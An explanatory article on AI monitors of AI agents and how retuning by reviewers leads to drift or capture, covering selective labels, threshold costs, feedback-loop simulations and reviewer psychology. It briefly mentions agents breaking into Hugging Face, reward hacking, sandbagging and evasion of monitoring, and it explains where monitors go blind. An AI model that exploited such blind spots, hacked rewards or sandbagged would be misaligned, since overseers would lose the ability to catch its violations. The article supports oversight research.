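# Drift and capture in AI monitors that human reviewers keep retuning

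## How a monitor learns from the people who check it

An AI monitor is a model that reads a stream of activity and flags items that seem to break a rule. Banks run monitors over payments, and social media platforms run them over posts. AI developers now run them over the work of their own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks such as writing and testing code with little supervision. People check the flags, and many organisations use their decisions to update the monitor, so each version flags somewhat different things from the last. These updates can improve the monitor, but they can also move the line between what it flags and what it lets pass, either because the reviewers err in a consistent direction or because the organisation benefits from fewer flags.

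A model does the first reading because there is too much for people to read. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, turned to language models to search transcripts of its model tests for cheating because reading every transcript by hand was infeasible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had the same problem in 2026 when it investigated a break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word-pieces long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) puts METR's bill for AI analysis at roughly $400,000.

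### The loop, step by step

The monitor scores each item for how suspicious it looks. An item may be one payment, one post or one agent run (everything an agent did on one task). If the monitor is a language model, its instructions are a prompt, which often includes a rubric (a written list of criteria). The organisation sets a threshold, and every item that scores above it becomes a flag, which banks call an alert. A reviewer looks at the evidence and confirms or dismisses the flag. If the organisation uses that decision to change the monitor, the decision is called a correction. The changed monitor scores the next day's items, and the process repeats.

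OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents had the first three steps in March 2026. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a model read each session after it ended and sent suspicious cases to people. By October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed four automated layers before any human response, starting with probes that read a model's internal activity and ending with an automated investigation. Reviewers at the end of such a chain mostly see the cases that earlier layers passed on.

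That limit applies to simple monitors too. Reviewers see only the items the monitor flagged for scoring above its threshold, so they can't correct it when a violation scores below. These missing corrections can distort later retraining.

### Four forms of retuning

Retuning means any change to a monitor after deployment: retraining it, moving its threshold, editing its prompt or rubric, or adding a rule that suppresses flags. Little published work records who makes these changes, but the access each change requires is a fair guide to who makes it.

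Retraining means adding reviewers' decisions to the training data and fitting the model again. Only people with access to the model and its training pipeline can do this, so machine-learning engineers or an outside vendor usually do it. Reviewers supply the labels but don't control what the model learns from them.

A threshold is a single number, and whoever is responsible for the review workload is the natural person to set it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), which compares monitors for the misuse of AI agents, likewise says that review capacity, rather than a precision target, determines the operating point in practice. It also points out that scores take only finitely many values, so if some share of harmless runs gets the top score, no threshold that flags anything can push the false positive rate below that share. A team that still wants fewer flags then has to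 use one of the other forms of retuning.

Anyone with access to a monitor's prompt or rubric can edit it without a training run. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, describes building a language-model judge this way. A Claude model expanded a rough description into a rubric, and the researchers rewrote it by hand where needed, taking particular care to avoid false positives in severe cases. They were open about this choice. But adding one sentence to a rubric, such as "deleting a test is fine when the user wants a quick build", can change the outcome for thousands of runs, and it will look as if the agents have improved to anyone who sees only the flags.

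A suppression rule blocks a monitor's flags on items that fit some description and leaves the rest of the monitor unchanged. The best evidence on these rules comes from computer security, where *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) followed nine years of edits to SigmaHQ, a public repository of handwritten detection rules. One of those rules raises an alert when someone deletes important scheduled tasks on a Windows machine. Upgrades of Microsoft's Defender antivirus kept setting it off, so a maintainer added an exception for machine accounts. This was sensible and better than the alternatives, since rewriting a rule is a lot of work and sometimes impossible, and deleting it gives up all its coverage. But the exception covers every deletion by a machine account, whatever the reason.

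Maintainers added such exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 86.7% were still in force three years after being added. Their explanation is that people reconsider a rule when it fires, and an exception stops it from firing on the cases that would make them reconsider. Exceptions to the only rule covering a given attack technique lasted about as long as the rest, although there were just 71 of them. The percentages may not carry over to an AI developer's monitor, because SigmaHQ's maintainers respond to reports from many organisations and their rules are handwritten, not trained. The mechanism probably still applies, since reviewers won't see the flags that an exception suppresses.

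The people who deal with noisy alerts tend to be the ones who control suppression. Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi (2026), in *How It's Made*, note from earlier research that security teams commonly tune the rulesets they buy by switching rules off, and seldom re-engineer a rule after reports of false positives. The people who write the rules often don't handle the alerts those rules produce. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of noisy detection rules, cites an analyst who blamed a rule engineer for a flood of alerts the analyst had to handle. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) lists blanket suppression rules among the ways analysts cope with long runs of useless alerts.

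### What a threshold costs

A monitor can make two kinds of mistakes. A false positive is a flag on an item that breaks no rule, and a miss is a violation the monitor fails to flag. Recall is the share of real violations the monitor flags, so 90% recall means a 10% miss rate. Precision is the share of flags that are real violations. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items the monitor flags. It is easy to confuse with precision, but the two behave very differently.

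Suppose a developer's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, and 100 of those runs are violations. The monitor has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, so it flags 90 of the violations and about 2,000 of the 99,900 harmless runs. Precision is therefore about 4%, and a reviewer finds about one violation in every 25 flags. At five minutes a flag, review takes about 174 hours a day, the work of about 22 people on eight-hour shifts.

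*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict misbehaviour, gives the general formula. With *b* for the base rate, the share of all items that are violations:

precision = (*b* × recall) / (*b* × recall + (1 − *b*) × false positive rate)

When *b* is tiny, harmless items far outnumber all others. Axelsson analyzed this problem for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in a detector's performance.

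The example's base rate of 0.1% is plausible, but real ones vary a lot. Zhang's judge found severe evasion of monitoring or review in 1.9% of 4,990 public coding sessions and in none of 3,671 sessions from Transluce's own staff. At a base rate of 2%, the example's monitor would have a precision of 48% with no change to the monitor. The example's 2% false positive rate is not too pessimistic either. Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors, another name for monitors, on agent transcripts that people had already labelled. At a 5% false positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all reward hacking (cheating on a task's scoring) and around 80% of sandbagging (hiding an ability). At that rate, 100,000 runs a day would produce about 5,000 false flags and more than 400 hours of review.

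Suppose the developer raises the threshold, and recall falls to 70% while the false positive rate falls to 0.2%. The monitor produces about 270 flags a day, and reviewing them takes about 22 hours. Precision rises to 26%, but misses also rise, from 10 a day to 30.

Almost everything the organisation can see has improved. Three reviewers can do the work of 22, and about one in four of the flags they check is a real violation. About 1,800 flags have disappeared, and nearly all were worthless. Only 20, or one in 91, were real violations, so a reviewer could fairly call checking them a waste of time. But the monitor now misses those 20 as well, and reviewers don't see misses because they never enter the queue. They do see false positives all day, so their complaints, however fair, favour fewer flags, which also lower the payroll. Court documents and leaked files contain real cases of thresholds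 set by cost.

Misses and false positives do different kinds of harm. *ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of monitors that check hacking agents' actions before they happen, treats a miss as the harm itself, because the agent has carried out a violation. A false positive sends a legitimate action to a person for review, and too many of these may lead to approval fatigue, in which people approve whatever they see. The study therefore recommends two settings, one that keeps recall high at low cost and one that raises recall as far as possible before precision collapses. The choice between them depends on how much harm a miss would do, which can't be inferred from flag counts.

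People don't always agree on what counts as a false positive. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite measurements from a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% were true attacks. Another 49% correctly matched what the rule described, but the activity had a business reason, and someone has to decide whether such a reason is good enough. In *MOSS* (2026), a study of a monitor for search and recommendation systems, experts reviewed 116 alerts. They counted 65 as real under the strict written definition, a precision of 56%, and 98, or 84.5%, under their own looser sense of what deserved a look. A monitor corrected by the looser standard would learn something different from one corrected by the strict standard.

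### Telling an improvement from a lower standard

A monitor can raise fewer flags because of at least three kinds of change. Recalibration is a deliberate change that makes the monitor fit its stated standard better. Drift happens when the standard the monitor applies changes without anyone deciding to change it. For example, a hundred suppression rules, each reasonable, can add up to a large blind spot. Capture is a change in the standard that serves the people burdened by flags, against the monitor's stated purpose. A manager who raises the threshold to fit a budget, while the written policy still requires catching every serious violation, has captured the monitor in this sense, even if the manager doesn't want to hide anything.

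The example shows why the number of flags isn't enough to tell them apart. The last row below adds an improved monitor, which has the original recall and the lower false positive rate.

| Setting | Recall | False positive rate | Flags a day | Precision | Review hours a day | Misses a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 90% | 2% | 2,088 | 4% | 174 | 10 |
| Higher threshold | 70% | 0.2% | 270 | 26% | 22 | 30 |
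| Better monitor | 90% | 0.2% | 290 | 31% | 24 | 10 |

The monitors in the last two rows produce almost the same review queue, yet one misses three times as many violations as the other. Reviewers also can't learn much about the agents' behavior from the number of flags. If the agents committed none of the 100 violations, the original monitor would still raise about 2,000 flags a day. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes a similar problem with alerts on disease data. When the day's alerts were dull, reviewers could not tell whether public health was calm or someone had set the thresholds badly.

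The rows differ in recall, measured against the stated standard. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a study of money-laundering alerts, makes a suitable comparison by holding recall at a fixed target and measuring how many alerts people would still have to handle. If the workload falls while recall stays at the target, the monitor has improved.

To measure recall, an organisation needs known violations, including some the monitor did not flag. These can come from a reference set, a fixed collection of items with trusted labels that the organisation uses to test every new version of the monitor. OpenAI lists a similar method, testing on recorded incidents. A reference set is easy to rerun, but it contains only the kinds of violation that somebody already knew about.

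The other source is a random audit, in which people review items drawn at random from those the monitor did not flag. It can find violations nobody expected, but it is slow when violations are rare. After the threshold rises in the example, 30 misses remain among about 99,700 unflagged runs, or about one in 3,300. At five minutes a run, auditors would need around 277 hours to find each miss. Checking unflagged cases is easier to justify where errors are more common. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI's detection rate was lowered, 17 jurisdictions still reached the target if people checked only the flagged cases, and 25 did if ordinary review also covered unflagged ones.

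Recall can show that a standard has slipped, but not whether drift or capture caused it. Telling the two apart requires knowing who made each change and what they stood to gain, which organisations seldom publish. No public source yet follows one AI developer's monitor through years of retuning. The available evidence is scattered across mathematical models and simulations of the loop, experiments on how reviewers' judgments shift, studies of fraud detection, the records of large platforms, court documents and leaks, AI developers' own disclosures, and trials of ways to hold a standard steady.

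## Models and simulations of the loop

Reviewers see only flagged items, so their corrections cover the monitor's false positives but almost none of its misses. For the developer with 100,000 agent runs a day, each day's review yields about 2,000 dismissals and 90 confirmations, but no information about the 10 misses. Researchers have used proofs and simulations to work out what repeated training on such data does to a model, mostly for applications in lending, medicine and image recognition.

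### Labels that exist only for flagged items

Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised it in 2017 in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as the example. A court learns whether a defendant would skip the hearing only if the judge releases them. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers had long studied a closely related problem, verification bias. Doctors who order the definitive test only for patients who already look ill can misjudge how accurate their first test was. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists content moderation and financial auditing among the other fields with the selective labels problem.

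False positives are quick to measure because few items are flagged, as *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) points out for AI-labelled data. Measuring misses requires a random audit, which takes much longer.

The usual remedy for an unrepresentative sample is to give underrepresented items more weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warned that standard corrections often fail here, even when the data record everything that influenced the original decision. With a hard threshold, for example, items below it never get labels, so there are no labeled examples to weight.

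*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the same trap in a proposed AI design where a fast component decides which actions to carry out. If it scores an action too low, the system never tries the action and never corrects the score. The suggested remedy is to give every action some minimum chance of being tried. Adding randomness only among actions that already passed the threshold doesn't help. For a monitor, the equivalent remedy is to audit unflagged items at random.

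Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, proved that retraining only on labelled items can produce a model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows. They had in mind lenders, who see repayments only from the applicants they accept, but their proof is easy to adapt to a monitor. Suppose every item is a violation, 90% of them of type A and 10% of type B. The monitor has a single adjustable number, which can't go below zero. Raising it increases the scores of type B and lowers those of type A. The best setting over all the items is zero, where the monitor flags both types. Above zero, it flags only type B. Reviewers correctly confirm every flag, and retraining on those confirmations pushes the number to its maximum. The monitor then has 100% precision and 10% recall.

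The example is deliberately extreme, since real activity is mostly harmless, but it shows that honest, accurate review isn't enough on its own. Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping the unlabelled items in training and assuming a near-worst case about their labels, within limits the organisation can justify. For the simple models they analyse, the possible error from one retraining depends on how many items lack labels and how uncertain those labels are. In lending simulations, the results were close to those from retraining with every label known. To use this method, a monitoring team would need a defensible range for the share of violations among unflagged items, which is hard to get without checking some of them.

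### A simple model of falling recall

A simple formula illustrates how reviewers' mistakes could combine with missing labels. Its rates don't come from any real monitor.

Let *r* be the monitor's recall. In each round of retuning, the monitor stops flagging a share *d* of the violations it used to catch, because reviewers wrongly dismissed others like them. Meanwhile a random audit finds a share *a* of the misses and teaches the monitor to catch them. Recall in the next round is then

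r(next) = r(1 − d) + a(1 − r)

With no audit, *a* is zero and each round multiplies recall by 1 − *d*. If recall starts at 0.9 and *d* is 0.05, it falls to 0.855 after one round and about 0.54 after ten. With an audit, recall *r* settles where losses equal gains, so *rd* = *a*(1 − *r*) and *r* = *a*/(*a* + *d*).

| Rounds of retuning | No audit (*a* = 0) | *a* = 0.05 | *a* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
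| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Long run | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

In the middle column, the audit recovers misses at the same 5% rate at which the monitor loses caught violations, yet recall falls to 0.5 because the rates apply to different amounts. At the start, the monitor loses 5% of 90 caught violations, or 4.5, while the audit recovers 5% of 10 misses, or 0.5. To hold recall at 0.9, *a* has to be nine times *d*, or 0.45.

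That would take a great deal of reviewer time if the monitor learned to catch only the exact runs the audit found. Finding 45% of the misses by random reading means reading 45% of the unflagged runs, or about 44,000 a day in the example. At five minutes each, this takes almost 3,700 hours, compared with 174 for reviewing the flagged runs. A random audit is practical only if learning from one miss helps the monitor catch many others. This is plausible when violations follow a few common patterns, but much less so when each one is different.

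The decline also depends on several assumptions. The first is that reviewers' mistakes follow a pattern the monitor can learn, so *d* depends on more than their error rate. If they wrongly dismiss one violation in twenty at random, the retrained monitor has little to learn from the errors, and *d* may be close to zero. If they always dismiss violations in which an agent deletes tests, the monitor can learn to dismiss them too.

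Even then, the decline stops if reviewers keep forgiving the same kinds of violation. Suppose they forgive deleted tests, which make up 10% of all violations, and judge everything else correctly. Recall can fall from 0.9 to about 0.8, but no further, because by then the monitor has stopped flagging deleted tests. A steady loss of 5% a round requires reviewers to keep forgiving new kinds of violation, perhaps because each round changes their sense of what is normal. Experiments on reviewers can test whether this happens.

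Setting *a* to zero assumes that misses never come to light by themselves, but in payment fraud they often do. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) simulates the opposite case in fraud detection, where payments the model lets through eventually turn out to be fraudulent or not, but nobody verifies the ones it blocks. False positives therefore enter the training data as fraud, which biases the model toward flagging more payments. An AI agent that quietly switches off a log may leave no victim to complain, so its developer can't count on misses coming to light this way.

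The formula also underestimates what monitors learn from good reviews. A confirmed flag may teach the monitor to catch similar violations it used to miss, which raises *a* without any audit. Keeping trusted labels from before deployment in the training data can lower *d*. Either effect could keep recall well above zero, and if *d* falls to zero, the decline stops.

### When reviewers defer to the monitor

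Besides making their own mistakes, reviewers can copy the monitor's. When a reviewer who trusts the monitor too much confirms a wrong flag, the monitor is retrained on the confirmation as if it were new evidence, and the next version flags similar items with more confidence. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024) formalises this situation. In it, each model learns from decisions that people made with the previous model's help, while the correct answers stay the same. The labels can then become less accurate even as people and the model agree.

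Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated an especially bad version of the loop in intensive care. A model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors who believe it switch the patient from treatment to palliative care, and the patient dies, so the hospital's records show a correct prediction. The researchers used data on 31,269 stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. They trained models on the earliest records and updated them as later ones arrived. Whenever a model wrongly predicted death, the simulation changed the record to a death with a probability equal to the doctors' trust in the model.

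The models started with a false positive rate of 20%. With complete trust, the rate kept rising with further updates. A model left unchanged after 1997 did better than one updated on the corrupted records but much worse than one updated on clean records. Regular retraining can therefore help or harm, depending on where the labels come from.

Two common safeguards failed to reveal the problem. AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, stayed stable because the ranking barely changed while the threshold moved. The researchers also reset the threshold after each update to return the false positive rate to 20%, but they calculated that rate partly from the corrupted records, which counted some false positives as correct predictions. An organisation that measures its monitor's precision by its reviewers' verdicts has the same weakness.

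More sceptical doctors slowed the rise considerably. The most effective practical fix was to discard, before retraining, every new record for which the model had predicted death. A monitoring team would find this hard to copy, because flagged items are usually the only ones with human labels.

A second study, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), named the effect and examined which design choices make it worse. It added data on incomes and credit risk, and mostly assumed the worst case, in which every false positive becomes a label. On the hospital data, the threshold with the best initial F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) had a false positive rate of 19%. A stricter threshold with a rate of 9% had a lower F1 score at first, but the model ranked patients better on average after 2002.

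In the simulation, human correction helped more than a stricter threshold. A model with a 20% false positive rate and a randomly chosen half of its errors corrected degraded considerably less than one with a 10% rate and no corrections, although both started by adding about the same number of wrong labels. Random correction removes some of the errors the model is most confident about, while a higher threshold removes only those near the threshold. This is encouraging for human review if reviewers correct the model's confident mistakes as readily as its uncertain ones.

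Frequent updates did more damage than rare ones when the researchers kept only a sliding window of recent data, but not when they accumulated all the data, including the original training set. At a 20% false positive rate, larger networks deteriorated faster than simple ones because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. All these networks were tiny compared with a language model, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

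Both studies simulate drift towards more flags, whereas an organisation trying to cut costs might want fewer. In the second, Adam and colleagues state that the results hold symmetrically if misses can change labels. This could happen if a monitoring team added unflagged runs to the training data as examples of harmless behaviour, since each miss would then train the next version to pass similar runs. The direction of drift therefore depends on whether more of the wrong labels in the training data come from deference to false flags or from missed runs labelled harmless.

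Finding those labels afterwards is difficult. On the credit data, none of the automatic methods in the 2022 study detected the model's own errors better than chance. Newer methods do very well on other kinds of error. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) includes a test on CIFAR-10N, a set of small images labelled by people. On the noisiest version of the dataset, the method removed 29.8% of the training images, and 97.5% of those had wrong labels. Retraining on the remaining images raised accuracy from 72.1% to 89.1%, compared with 73.0% when the same number of images was removed at random. But the people who made those labelling mistakes had not seen the model's answers. A model is unlikely to flag a wrong label that began as its own answer.

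*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) extends the question to language models. In each round, one to three simulated people repeat an AI-derived report, with the number set by a trust rule, and the model then reassesses its confidence. No new evidence arrives during the three rounds, so any change in confidence comes from repetition. With a Qwen model, the study's training method reduced the average number of repeats over the three rounds from 5.4 to 4.5, where the lowest possible number is three. As in the hospital studies, a fixed rule determines how the simulated people behave, and real reviewers may defer more or less.

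### Training on a model's own labels

An organisation can save review time by letting a model label some of its own training data. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, asked when this makes an existing bias grow. They first train a model on human-labelled data. Each round, they add *m* new examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the current model, then retrain on all the data so far. They define bias by a chosen statistic, such as how often the model labels women as nurses, and measure how far that statistic moves from its value in the original human-labelled data.

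The bias can stay bounded forever. Let δ be the most that one training run adds to the bias already in its data. Then the total shift is never more than

((m + k) / m) × δ

If people label half of the new examples, the limit is 2δ. If they label a tenth, it is 10δ, and if they label none, this formula gives no limit. The result requires δ to stay small for any mixture of labels that might arise along the way, a condition Taori and Hashimoto call consistent calibration.

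A model can skew the next dataset by choosing the most likely label for each case. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photos of women in healthcare, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always chooses the more likely label calls everyone a nurse, which makes nurses overrepresented in the next dataset. Labeling a random two thirds as nurses would produce more individual errors but keep the proportion right.

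The same could happen to an ambiguous kind of agent behaviour that is a violation one time in three. A monitor that always gives the more likely answer approves every case. If its answers become training labels, the next version's training data will understate how often this behaviour is a violation.

In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, the loop stayed stable for image classification with a skewed set of labels, in line with the theory. But gender bias grew significantly when models described who was doing what in a picture. In text generation, toxicity and repetition increased, but much less when the model sampled its words than when it searched for the most probable text. One unstable system became much steadier after the researchers deliberately overfitted it to its training data, which made its output resemble that data more closely.

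The bound is less reassuring for monitors than it looks, because it assumes that the *m* human labels cover items drawn from the full stream and that the model hasn't influenced them. Corrections on flagged items violate the first assumption, and corrections by reviewers who have seen the monitor's verdict may violate the second. A monitor could therefore receive 2,000 corrections a day without any of them counting toward the theorem's *m*.

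More recent work suggests that runaway amplification is fairly rare, at least for the personality and beliefs of language models. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as sycophancy, superstition or misanthropy, then trained successive models on their predecessors' output. They counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points out of 100 higher than the first trained model's. When the output consisted of documents, amplification occurred in only 12 of 270 trials. In one chat experiment, increasing the number of starting examples from 24 to 26 turned amplification into decay.

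The exception was preference training, in which each cycle taught the model to prefer its latest answers over those of the original model. Traits grew reliably when each cycle continued from the previous model's weights, and mostly stopped growing when each cycle started from the original model. Restarting from a trusted version therefore looks like an easy precaution for a monitor too, though Roe and colleagues tested models' writing rather than their flagging decisions. Restarting also doesn't remove a bias already in the data, and many of the traits they studied simply persisted.

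A loop can also stabilise around inaccurate predictions. One simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) starts with an unbiased recommendation model whose decisions make the predicted outcome more or less likely by 20%. After roughly 10,000 steps, its predictions stabilise about 0.2 away from users' true interests, in opposite directions for two groups. A steady monthly number of flags therefore isn't evidence that a monitor still applies its original standard.

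Self-training can improve a model. *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining* (2025) analyses repeated retraining on a model's own predictions when the given labels are noisy, and discusses a variant that keeps only the examples where the label and the prediction match. This filter makes sense if people and the model make independent mistakes, because agreement is then evidence that both are right. If reviewers copy the monitor, the filter keeps the copied errors and discards the corrections.

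### Learning from reviewers who make mistakes

Active learning, in which a system chooses which items people should label next, suits tasks where the interesting items are rare. *FAST²* (Yu and Menzies, 2017) used it to help researchers find relevant papers for literature reviews. In its four datasets, between 0.8% and 2.6% of the candidate papers were relevant, which is close to the base rates in some monitoring. The tool periodically sent people the labels that differed most from the model's predictions to recheck, which corrected most of the human errors with little extra work.

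Rechecking labels that conflict with the monitor's predictions would also help its reviewers, especially with careless dismissals of obvious violations. This works less well as the monitor learns a mistake that reviewers share. Once it has learned to classify deleting tests as acceptable, its predictions match the labels of reviewers who make the same mistake, so those labels are not flagged for rechecking. Yu and Menzies's tool also estimated how many relevant papers remained unread, so users could estimate recall as well as count the papers already found.

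Asking people only about doubtful cases can also skew the training data. *Combining Self-labeling with Selective Sampling* (2023) tested a system that labelled an item itself when its confidence exceeded 0.95 and requested the true label when its confidence was low. The data had three classes of equal size, one of them easier to learn. The training set became unbalanced even though every label the system requested was correct. A monitor that confidently passes a violation would likewise never send it to a reviewer.

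Newer active-learning systems can still leave the reviewers' own standard unexamined. *Careful Judge* (2026) describes a method that learns how human and AI decisions differ, sends uncertain cases to people, and guarantees that its decisions match human judgment to a chosen degree. The method treats human judgment as reliable but costly. If the reviewers' standard slips, the guarantee makes the system's decisions slip too.

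A written rubric may not fully protect a language-model monitor from drift, because part of the monitor's standard can sit outside it. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) tested how much. Their dataset contained shopping-chatbot replies that three people had each rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. They left the language models unchanged and trained 32 strings of numbers, placed before the usual text input, to make the models' ratings match the average human rating, rounded to a whole number.

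This improved agreement with the raters for all four models on all three qualities, compared with the short rubric alone. The learned numbers also led to better agreement than the longer guideline the raters had received. When the researchers then removed the rubric, the larger Qwen model agreed with the raters at least as well, although a change in how the researchers read out its scores may explain the small gains. A Llama model did worse, with agreement on toxicity falling from 0.75 to 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

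So at least one model could apply a standard that appeared nowhere in its instructions. Janusko and colleagues couldn't establish whether it had learned the task or the raters' habits, and they say the results don't support a clean division between the two. Some of what it learned was clearly about toxicity in general, because the toxicity training also improved agreement with human ratings on a separate dataset. But the main test measures agreement with the same group of raters who supplied the training labels. If those raters shared a mistake, a judge that copied it would score higher than one that applied the rubric correctly. The larger Qwen model scored higher than two GPT models that had only the short rubric, but the scores don't show which model interpreted the rubric better.

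The experiment covers only one round of fitting, but it matters for retuning because the monitor's behaviour can change while the rubric stays the same word for word.

### How often the conditions hold

*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a field measurement of these loops. It examines CHARTwatch, a system that has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since October 2020. The researchers followed up 100 consecutive alerts with surveys and chart reviews, and used the findings to choose realistic settings for simulated retraining. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts, so they weren't simply deferring to the system.

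One such loop starts with a correct alert. Staff treat the patient, the patient recovers, and the record makes the alert look like a false positive. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) describes how updating a risk score that already guides treatment can distort it in this way. The same could happen to a monitor that blocks an agent's actions before they do damage, if reviewers judge flags by whether harm followed. Reviewers would then wrongly dismiss correct flags, and retuning on those dismissals would lower the monitor's recall, even if the reviewers were careful and under no pressure.

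At CHARTwatch, contaminated records changed the model's AUC by less than 2% at any one retraining, though the changes added up over time. Retraining without the patients who had an alert but no bad outcome may help. *Validation is not enough*, a study of deployed clinical AI, recommends early-warning signals that don't depend on outcome labels, partly because a model's influence on treatment can bias the labels that auditors use.

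The mathematics shows that a monitor can drift under ordinary conditions if people label only what it flags, their errors lean the same way or copy the monitor's, and few independent labels enter the training data. It doesn't show how often these conditions occur together. Adam and colleagues chose their trust levels and describe their first study as a worst-case analysis, and the 5% loss in the recall formula is arbitrary. An AI developer would need to know how often its reviewers wrongly dismiss the same sort of violation, how many missed violations are discovered some other way, and how many labels come from people who hadn't seen the monitor's verdict. Developers can't get these numbers from the hospital figures, because patients' outcomes eventually become known whether or not the model raised an alert, while an agent's hidden violation may never be discovered.

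## Experiments on how reviewers' judgments shift

In the recall formula, a monitor's recall keeps falling only if reviewers keep dismissing new kinds of violation. Psychologists have long studied how people's judgments shift when they check one item after another. Some conditions make people overlook more, and others make them object to things they used to accept. Most participants in these studies were students or online volunteers looking at dots, letters or X-rays, so the effects may differ in size for people who review AI agents for a living.

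### Missing rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), where volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures of objects. When the researchers cut the share of pictures containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that volunteers missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Later studies found the same effect with mammograms, skin lesions, driving hazards and luggage.

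The luggage experiment shows that people can miss more targets even when the targets are no harder to spot. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes how researchers asked members of the public to look for guns and knives in X-rays of bags. The threats were the same in both conditions, but 20 of them might be spread over 40 bags in one and over 1,000 bags in the other. People missed about 20% of the threats when half the bags contained one, and about 40% when only 2% did.

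*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, the amount of evidence people wanted before reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychological effect. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. The true increase may be smaller, because small studies tended to report bigger shifts and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

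Requiring more evidence before stopping a bag makes sense when threats are rare, if all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose a volunteer misses 20% of the threats and wrongly stops 20% of the harmless bags when half the bags contain a threat. The standard model treats the evidence from harmless and dangerous bags as two overlapping bell curves. Under that model, if only 2% of bags contain a threat, this volunteer would make the fewest total mistakes by setting a threshold so high that they miss about 93% of the threats. The real volunteers missed 40%, so they raised their threshold by less than the model would recommend.

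Reviewers face the same temptation. In the developer's original queue, where 4% of flags are violations, a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 96% of the time. An organisation that rates its reviewers by overall accuracy therefore rewards dismissals.

A monitor retrained on these judgments would miss more violations. Reviewers who want more evidence will tend to dismiss whole groups of borderline violations, such as runs where an agent skips a required check and gives a plausible reason, and the monitor can learn that pattern.

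The rarity of each kind of target also affects how often people spot it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers who see plenty of common violations may therefore still miss an unusual kind. Their corrections would then be least reliable for the violations the monitor has the fewest examples of.

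Retuning also changes how common violations are in the reviewers' queue. Raising the threshold in the earlier example increases the share of flags that are real violations from 4% to 26%, which should make reviewers more willing to confirm a violation. Random audits are much harder, because after the threshold rises only about one unflagged run in 3,300 (0.03%) is a violation. For comparison, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate of cancers in North American breast screening at three or four per 1,000 women.

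If auditors recognise only 60% of the violations they read, they will estimate 18 misses a day when there are really 30. Assuming reviewers confirm all 70 flagged violations, the developer will calculate a recall of 80% instead of the true 70%. The errors would cancel out if reviewers overlooked flagged violations at the same rate, but that is unlikely because violations are much more common among flagged items.

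### Lapses of attention

Attention also fades over a long watch. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour.

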